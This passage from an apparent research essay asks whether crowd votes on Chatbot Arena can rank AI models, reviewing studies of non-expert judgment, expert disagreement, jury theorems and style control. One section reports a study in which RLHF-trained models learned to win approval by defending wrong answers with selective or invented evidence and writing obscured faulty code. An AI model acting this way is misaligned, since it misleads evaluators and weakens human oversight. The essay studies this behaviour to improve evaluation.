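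A 1981 review of earlier studies found a correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Gonzalez reanalysed this research in 2017 and added newer studies. They found that many of the high correlations came from very small studies, and that almost no relationship remained after they allowed for this and for what students already knew.

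### Patients and hospitals

Medical care has many credence qualities, since few patients know which tests or drugs they should have received. *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care* (Chang et al., 2006) studied 236 people aged 65 or older who were at risk of declining health. It compared each patient's overall rating of their care with how well that care met 207 indicators of good care for 22 conditions, such as pneumonia and heart disease, based on medical records and interviews.

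In a study of 236 frail older people, patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average, although they had received the recommended care only 55% of the time, according to RAND (2006), the research organisation that led the study. Patients whose doctors communicated well gave higher ratings, but technical quality had no significant association with the ratings. A sample this small could easily miss a weak association, and frail older people may judge differently from other patients. Still, the study does not support using one patient's rating as a measure of technical quality.

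Patient ratings seem to track technical quality better when whole hospitals are compared. *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) compared patient surveys with technical performance in 927 US hospitals. Hospitals that patients rated highly and would recommend tended to perform better on the technical measures, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.63.

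These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance of ranking two hospitals correctly. If both measures follow a normal distribution, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The chance is 55% when r is 0.15, hardly better than a coin toss, and 72% when r is 0.63.

Both studies could be right. Averaging many patients' ratings removes much of the variation from individual temperament and luck. Hospitals may also differ in how well they are run, and one that answers call bells quickly may also give antibiotics on time, so ratings from patients who notice only the call bells can still provide information about the antibiotics. Inferring dangerous capabilities from votes relies on a similar link between what voters notice and what they cannot. The range from 0.15 to 0.63 suggests that the strength of this link has to be measured separately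 for each skill.

### Ranking mathematics without understanding it

Education researchers have tested a method very close to Arena's, called comparative judgement. Judges pick the better of two pieces of work without a marking scheme, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. The method relies on people being more consistent when they compare two things than when they score one on its own, a finding that the psychologist Louis Thurstone built on in the 1920s.

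In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock compared how experts, peers and novices judged the work of first-year mathematics students at a British university. The students had 15 minutes and one side of paper to explain the properties of an unusual function of two variables, including where it was continuous. The judges then saw pairs of answers and decided which in each pair showed better understanding. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the peers were 193 of the students themselves, and the novices were nine postgraduates in other subjects who had never taken a calculus course. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers analysed 1,217 judgements from the novices and the same number from each half of the expert group and each half of the peer group.

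When Jones and Alcock split the experts into two halves, the halves' scores for 168 answers correlated at 0.86. The peers' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77, and the novices' scores did so at 0.64. By the formula above, the novices would put about 72% of random pairs in the same order as the experts, and the peers would do so for about 78%. The two halves of the experts would agree on about 83%. Jones and Alcock had expected the novices to do badly.

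The novices seem to have relied on appearance. In interviews, they explained their choices only by presentation. One preferred an answer for its clearer diagrams but admitted not really understanding the mathematics. The researchers used the size of each scanned file as a rough measure of how much the student had written, and it correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' scores. Students who understood more wrote more, so a novice who favoured fuller pages would often choose the better answer.

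The novices' success has limits that matter for votes on AI. The students had written for their lecturers and had no reason to impress people who knew no calculus. If they had known that novices would judge their work, the weaker students could have filled the page with neat diagrams, and length would have become a less reliable clue. Goldman, citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer, similarly argues that demeanour in court is an especially poor guide to expertise when there is a lucrative market for demeanour itself. AI developers have commercial reasons to make answers look good to the people who compare them.

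The novices' ranking was also very consistent. It scored 0.97 on a measure of reliability where 1 is perfect, while the rankings from the two halves of the expert group scored 0.93 and 0.89. The small number of novices may explain part of this, but the result shows that a ranking can be precise without accurately measuring understanding. Arena's published margins of error have the same limitation, because they show only how much a rating might change with more votes of the same kind.

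The answers varied widely in quality, which made them easier to rank. If they had varied half as much and the novices had made errors of the same size, the novices' correlation with the experts would have fallen from 0.64 to about 0.38, and they would have put about 63% of pairs in the right order. The models at the top of Arena's text leaderboard are probably much closer in everyday quality than a class of first-year students.

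The peers did better than the novices, but their partial knowledge caused its own mistakes. One student complained that at least half of the answers wrongly described the function as continuous everywhere, and that the people who wrote them would probably mark a correct answer as wrong. Voters who share a popular misconception could likewise reject a chatbot's correct answer, perhaps more confidently than voters who know nothing about the subject.

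Pairwise comparison works well when the judges know the subject. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal documents that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. Rankings from the lawyers' pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for scores from detailed marking schemes. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. Arena's use of comparisons is therefore reasonable, and the doubts are about what its voters know. Yang and colleagues also warn that judges can agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

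### Conditions that help non-experts

Non-experts do best when they can see the outcome for themselves. Suppose a novice watches two models attempt the same ten hacking tasks and counts how many flags each one captures. If one model has a 70% chance of solving each task and the other has a 30% chance, the better model will capture more flags about 95% of the time. The novice needs no knowledge of hacking to compare the counts, but someone with that knowledge must first build the tasks.

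Feedback has to arrive in time and point to the right cause. Someone who runs a script learns within seconds whether it works, and can vote accordingly. The Air Force students received their feedback a course later, after they had filled in the evaluations. The result of a research plan may come months after the vote, and a failure might be due to the plan, its execution, or an idea that was worth trying but turned out to be false.

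Letting rival experts question each other can help non-experts decide whom to believe. In court, a lawyer can press a witness on a weak point that the jury would not have noticed. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Goldman's warning about polish applies here too, because a skilled debater may win with the weaker case.

Some shared knowledge also helps, even if it falls well short of expertise. When judging ordinary code, Arena's many programmers are probably similar to Jones and Alcock's peers. Most of them would be closer to the novices when judging an exploit for a browser's memory management, although they might still notice code that could not run.

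These conditions favour some parts of research engineering over others. A programmer with the right hardware can time two versions of some code and see which is faster, without being able to write either. A choice of which experiment to run next is much harder to judge from the answer alone. Someone with a copy of the vulnerable software and a safe place to run an exploit can easily check whether it works, but a voter with only a browser has neither.

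## How non-experts judge AI answers they cannot check

Researchers have had people judge AI answers much as Arena voters do, and have used a test, a panel of experts or an answer key to determine which answers were right. Several of the best-known experiments used models that are years out of date, so their error rates do not carry over to current systems. The kinds of mistake people made are more likely to persist, because they depend on what a reader can see in an answer.

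### Choosing between answers without the knowledge

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right (74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed), while highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right. The non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing would score 25%.

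From these scores we can roughly estimate how often such people would vote for the right answer. Suppose the non-experts knew some of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. To score 34%, they would have to know 12% of the answers, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would then pick the right one 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). By the same calculation, the experts would pick it about 77% of the time.

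A large crowd with an average accuracy of 56% could often find the right answer by majority vote, as long as the people who did not know the answer guessed blindly. But people taking GPQA chose between options presented without supporting arguments. A chatbot also gives arguments for its answer, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could make people who would otherwise have guessed choose it with confidence.

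People do better when they can check an answer, or when the gap in quality is large. Voters in the Arena data that Jung and colleagues studied chose the right mathematical response 74% of the time. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people who had the relevant background text compared 96 pairs of answers and rated the two answers equally good in 39. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. The experiment had no group without the text, so it does not show how much the text helped.

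People can also pick the better answer without finding the errors in the worse one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' advice about drug treatment with a chatbot's. Out of 70 cases, a beginner preferred the physicians' answer in 69, an advanced evaluator in 68 and an expert in all 70. Yet the beginner saw factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the evaluators scored 0.94 on which answer was better and only 0.49 on which answers contained errors. This result favours preference votes, since the beginner almost always chose the same answer as the expert despite being unreliable at identifying errors. However, the physicians' advice was evidently much better than the chatbot's, and a beginner in this field may still know more about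 drugs than most people who vote on AI answers.

### Answers with the style of a better model

In early 2023, many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several such imitation models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's conversations did not improve scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, and some scores fell.

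One prompt asked how a machine-learning method improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the imitation model both replied with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation model had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its knowledge, and that crowd workers who lacked expertise or spent little time could miss the errors. The researchers had left coding prompts out of the comparison because they did not think crowd workers could review them reliably.

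In the same experiment, both the workers' ratings and the benchmark scores rose when Gudibande and colleagues started from a larger and more capable model. The imitation models had all learned the same style, so style probably did little to separate them, and the workers' preferences followed real differences in ability. But the workers misjudged how close the imitation models were to ChatGPT, because the shared style hid a large difference in knowledge.

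Programmers can miss errors in AI answers about code, even though they can run the code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found errors in 52% of them. They then had 12 programmers compare some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, producing 56 pairs of ratings. The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, although all 12 had tried out code from at least one answer. They often missed errors that would have taken a full programming set-up or long documentation to check. When asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions.

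The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If about three-quarters of the ChatGPT answers in the comparison were wrong, people who ignored correctness would have produced about the same figure, so the 77% may not mean that the programmers were drawn to wrong answers. They also preferred the human answers overall and rated them as more correct, so a ranking based on their votes would have put the more accurate source first. Six of the programmers blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one.

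Medical advice is harder to test at home than code. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors online and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians assessed the AI answers and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing the source. On average, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and the high-accuracy ones higher than the doctors'. They may therefore have noticed some of the difference in accuracy, but not enough to rate the low-accuracy answers below the doctors'.

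The "low accuracy" group includes some mild cases, since an answer fell into it even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". Length does not explain the result, because the AI answers were slightly shorter than the doctors' on average. In a separate experiment, people said they understood the AI answers better, but they correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer only about half the time. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so giving more weight to confident people would not have helped.

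More recent medical evidence is mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on the accuracy and tone of chatbot advice, participants mostly agreed with accurate advice, but their reactions to inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism to widespread agreement, depending on the scenario. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers, and people often judge them more complete. Clinicians who checked such answers generally found no major harmful errors. Patients who prefer the longer AI answer may therefore often be right, even though they cannot check it.

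### Training a model to win approval

None of these experiments measured how a model's training affects the errors that people miss. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train most chatbots, including ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could spot errors in a model's answers before and after the model had this training.

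In the reading task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The answer key came from several people who had worked without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

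Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one using people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of code to train the programming model this way. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

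| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

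The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The second row is the most relevant to Arena, because that model learned what Arena's voters liked. It became much better at defending wrong answers, though it answered correctly barely more often.

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The errors had become harder to find. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with selective or invented evidence that people found convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled, so students relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 27%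 of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was clearly laid out and the students could find its mistake.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The fault therefore lay in a reward that scored undetected errors as highly as correct answers, and RLHF does not have to produce misleading answers. A developer that rewards both approval and checked correctness would presumably get results in between.

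The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators saw one answer at a time. A second answer with a different conclusion might have alerted them to some of the errors. On the other hand, an Arena voter who has not read the source material or run the program has less information than these evaluators had.

### Code that works and code that is safe

Security flaws are especially hard to notice, because a program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker in. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks that invited security mistakes. An assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, was available to 33 of the participants, and the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. The table shows how many of each group's solutions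 the researchers graded as secure.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The group without the assistant was so small that one person shifts its results by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

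The results on confidence were more uniform. On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who had produced insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than those who had produced secure ones. On the folder task, average trust on a five-point scale was 4.0 among those with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones. On the signing task, one participant accepted an insecure answer, tested that it worked and submitted it.

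A newer experiment with professionals partly supports these findings. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 freelance developers and told them they would be assessed on security as well as working code. Each developer did one task with the assistant GitHub Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. No solution to either task was fully secure. The developers assessed their own work 88 times and disagreed only 11 times that they had solved the task securely.

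Mousavi and colleagues did not reproduce the finding that AI help makes people more overconfident. Copilot had no significant effect on security or on the developers' view of it, and the developers overlooked security flaws with and without AI. The standard was also strict. On one task, every solution left out a check that the program had reached the right server, so any developer who felt confident was wrong. Still, few of these developers would probably have voted for one chatbot over another because it included that check.

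AI assistants have made this kind of judgment more common. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, describes how they have shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it while reviewing the AI's code. Many people also publish "vibe-coded" software, which an AI writes from their instructions, and they may never have read the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications it examined, and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. The owners had evidently found the applications good enough to release, but the study did not ask them whether they thought the applications were safe.

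No participants in these studies judged an attack. But a voter comparing two reports of software flaws has to decide whether either flaw is real, which takes much the same knowledge as noticing the flaw. The studies give little reason to think that ordinary programmers could tell by reading whether a reported flaw is real.

### Charts and correctness in data-science reports

The closest test of votes on research work is *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used recent models and copied Arena's method. On its site, people upload their own data, describe the analysis they want and compare complete reports from two AI agents. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. When users gave reasons, they chose "more complete" in 61% of cases and "more accurate" in 49%.

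Sun and colleagues then looked for measurable features associated with winning, controlling for which models were competing. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. This would equal about 90 rating points on Arena's scale, five times the effect of the same advantage in bold text in the French votes. Tables and longer running times had effects nearly as large, while the number of words had no clear effect of its own. Some of this preference is reasonable, because an agent that works longer and plots more of the data may well have done a better analysis.

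To separate appearance from soundness, the researchers asked three AI models to judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the AI judges did so in 68% to 78%. In one example, the data came from subjects followed over time, some of whom dropped out early. The user preferred the report with the stronger charts, but all three AI judges preferred the other report. Two of them explained that it handled the incomplete records properly and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

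This evidence is only suggestive. With 37 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the users' figure runs from about 26% to 57%, which includes an even split. The AI judges also decided which report counted as more correct, so their high scores are partly guaranteed. The users also knew what they wanted from their data, which the judges could only infer from the prompt. But an even split would still be a poor result for premise 1, since it would mean that better charts were enough to offset correctness when the two conflicted.

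### Experts make mistakes too

Using expert judges does not remove the problem. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts, four of them with doctorates, to rank long AI-written reports on questions in computer science. Comparing three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes. When two experts ranked the same pair of reports, they agreed 55.0% of the time if a tie from one and a winner from the other counts as disagreement, and 82.9% if such cases get half credit. The experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality, as the leading models on Arena are.

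The researchers also varied how well the experts knew the subject. In one condition, the experts judged reports on existing questions in or near their field. In another, they wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately. An AI judge's scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first condition and 57.3% in the second. Hwang and colleagues took this as a sign that AI judges agree more with general researchers than with specialists. They may be right, but the figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

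In a follow-up, the experts reviewed cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, and they could read its reasons. They often deferred to the AI on the questions close to their field. On their own topics, they deferred less and more often attributed the disagreement to a difference of opinion. A plausible explanation may therefore still persuade a judge who knows a field moderately well.

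Experts sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, and neither is necessarily wrong. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get an AI model to predict how each of nine experts scored business proposals. Giving the model an expert's own account of their criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or made up reasons afterwards. Either way, differences between experts' standards affect the results of a test that uses expert opinion in place of a measured outcome.

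Experts can misjudge even the effect of AI on their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They had done the work themselves, but they could not see how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. METR could estimate this only by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and measuring the time. The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown may have disappeared.

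### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

Premise 2, that pooling many votes removes voters' errors, holds for blind guesses on GPQA-style questions. It also holds for many differences in taste, such as when one expert cares most about citations and another about relevance. The evaluators who compared physicians' answers with a chatbot's disagreed about which answers contained errors but agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better.

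Most voters share a preference for charts, confident explanations and an orderly layout, so these preferences do not cancel out when votes are combined, and their effect can be large enough to make the majority wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, where each question had two options, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before the model was trained on people's judgments and 41.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. If every question were equally hard and 101 such evaluators voted independently, the majority would be right more than 90% of the time before the training and only about 4% of the time afterwards.

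A shared preference distorts a ranking only if the models differ in what voters like. If two chatbots write equally polished answers, a taste for polish favors neither. This is probably why the crowd workers could tell the larger imitation models from the smaller ones. Votes between leading chatbots would also avoid this distortion if their styles were nearly the same, but the *DSArena* votes suggest that current models' reports still differ in ways that people reward.

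Security flaws that voters don't notice can either add noise to the votes or bias them towards unsafe code. If one model's code lacks a safety check and the two answers otherwise look alike, the votes will split evenly and the flaw will add only noise. But if leaving out the check makes the code shorter and easier to read, voters may lean towards the unsafe version without knowing that the two differ in safety.

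Telling the two kinds of mistake apart requires many people to judge the same pair of answers. If they are guessing, their votes should split about evenly, whereas a shared preference would lead most of them to the same wrong answer. *DSArena* has only one human vote on each pair of reports, so its data cannot show which kind of mistake occurred on any particular pair.

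## What pooling many votes corrects and what it leaves

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each member must have the same chance of being right, that chance must be above one half, and the members' errors must be statistically independent. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

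If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, about 551 will vote correctly on average, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly, which would be more than three times the typical deviation below the average. The majority is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 0.1% of the time.

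| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 60% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

The voters in the last column are also right 55% of the time on average, but a quarter of the questions mislead most of them, perhaps because the wrong answer comes with a better explanation. With many voters, the majority vote is right on almost all of the other questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy stays at about 75% however many more people vote.

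Even people who vote in private and never communicate can make the same mistake, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem in which large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups. Roughly, it requires people to do well on more questions than they do badly on. The crowd in the last column improves overall as it grows, but it gets worse on the misleading questions. If exploits are among those questions, adding voters could make a ranking worse on exploits even as it improves overall.

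Jurors all consider the same case, whereas Arena's voters mostly judge different answers to different prompts. A misleading argument therefore usually affects only one vote, and the resulting errors tend to even out over thousands of prompts. Pooling does not correct for a model's habits, such as writing long, confident explanations, because they can affect every vote on that model.

### Finding what an informed minority knows

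When most people are wrong, the votes may still contain enough information to find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. A minority said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident voters did not help, because both groups were about equally confident.

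The researchers also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. On average, people predicted a larger share of "yes" votes than there actually was, so "no" was more popular than predicted. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer, which in this case was correct.

To see the reasoning behind the method, suppose that 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, should predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, even though it gets only 40% of the votes.

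Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on US state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions answered by workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On 81% of these general-knowledge questions, the average prediction of how the vote would split was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. Predictions so close to even left the method little room to overturn the majority.

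When art professionals judged the prices of artworks, voting made their shared bias worse. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional allowed for the fact that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that fact many times. The surprisingly popular method reduced the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

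To use this method, Arena would have to show the same two answers to many people and ask each person what share of the others would choose A. Some voters would have to know the right answer and, ideally, realise that most people do not. Suppose A's exploit works and B's does not. A tenth of the voters can tell and choose A, while the rest prefer B by 60% to 40% because its explanation is clearer. A gets 46% of the votes (10% + 36%) and loses. If the uninformed voters predict that 35% will choose A, and the informed ones predict 40%, the average prediction is 35.5%. A's actual share is higher than that, so the method picks A. But if the uninformed voters predict an even split, the average prediction rises to 49%, and the method picks B because A's share falls short of it.

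If no voter can tell whether an exploit works, the method cannot reveal it either. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method's results depend on what voters know, and that the answer best supported by the evidence may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. Voters might also give false predictions to help a model they favour, although paying them for accurate predictions can discourage this.

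### Experts and crowds with the same ranking

Experts and non-experts can disagree about many individual answers and still rank models identically. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so Jha's main analysis used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed among themselves. The two groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including cases where one group called a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under either group's judgments.

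In a second collection, from the benchmark MT-Bench, the researchers who built the benchmark and a group of recruited experts judged answers from a different set of six models. The two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, but they again ranked the models identically.

The 9.2% figure excludes comparisons on which the annotators were split. When Jha included all 10,461 comparisons, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving splits. Jha also had only two experts per comparison and so could not measure how often one pair of experts would contradict another, which makes it hard to know how much of the disagreement came from expertise.

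Jha argues that the identical rankings are much weaker evidence than they look. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them, and these relative changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping, but didn't. When Jha repeatedly drew random samples from the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of them.

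A longer leaderboard that covers the same range of win rates has smaller gaps between models. With ten evenly spaced models, neighbours are 2.2 points apart, and each pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. Multiplying the unrounded chances that each of the nine neighbouring pairs stays in order gives only about a 14% chance that none of them swaps.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
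|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

A ranking of twenty models could contain several single changes of place and still have most pairs in the right order. These errors matter more on Arena because the leading models are so close together. Near an even split, 2.6 percentage points correspond to about 18 rating points, and the top fifteen models in November 2026 were within 34 points of each other. If experts and other voters on Arena differed as much as they did in MultiPref, an expert ranking could order those fifteen quite differently.

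The study does not show what would happen with exploits. Jha describes MultiPref's experts as "screened domain experts" but does not say what they had to know to qualify, or how the results varied by subject. The experts gave preferences too, so a disagreement between them and the crowd does not show who was right. Security researchers judging exploits could run the code, and might disagree with the crowd far more often than MultiPref's experts did. Their disagreements might also consistently favour the same models, in which case their ranking would differ from the crowd's however many votes Arena collected.

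Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer that replaces human voters with AI judges may therefore be measuring something closer to the crowd's taste than to expert judgment. The AI judges were also unreliable, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the model, when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

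### Length, formatting and tone

Arena tries to estimate how much voters' taste for long answers affects the ratings, and to remove that effect. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the site introduced style control. The ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation explains votes only by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds the differences between the two answers:

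ln(P / (1 − P)) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

P is the chance that A wins, and β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models. The four z's measure how much the answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The γ's are the effects of those differences on voters. Arena's software estimates the β's and γ's together, and it can separate them because models write longer answers to some prompts than to others.

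Each difference is a fraction of the combined total for the two answers. The difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens is 20/1,020, or 0.02, while the difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens is 20/60, or 0.33. The software then rescales these differences so that their effects are comparable. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length is worth about 43 rating points, and the same advantage in bold text about 3.

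For example, a model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival has log-odds of 0.405, which equals a lead of 70 rating points. If its answers are consistently one unit longer than the rival's, style control attributes 0.249 of the 0.405 to length. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to 54% of votes, so the lead shrinks to 27 points.

In August 2024, style control moved OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first.

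Style control removes too much if some answers are longer because they are better, since it treats part of the improvement as an effect of length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which lengthens an answer and may also improve it. LMSYS hoped to use randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

The style adjustment removes too little if voters respond to features it does not measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the method because newer models seemed more expressive. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may be associated with better answers, so adjusting for tone, like adjusting for length, may also remove real differences in quality. Even with these additions, a sound explanation and one based on invented evidence would get the same adjustment if they had the same length, layout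 and tone.

### Different tastes or too few votes

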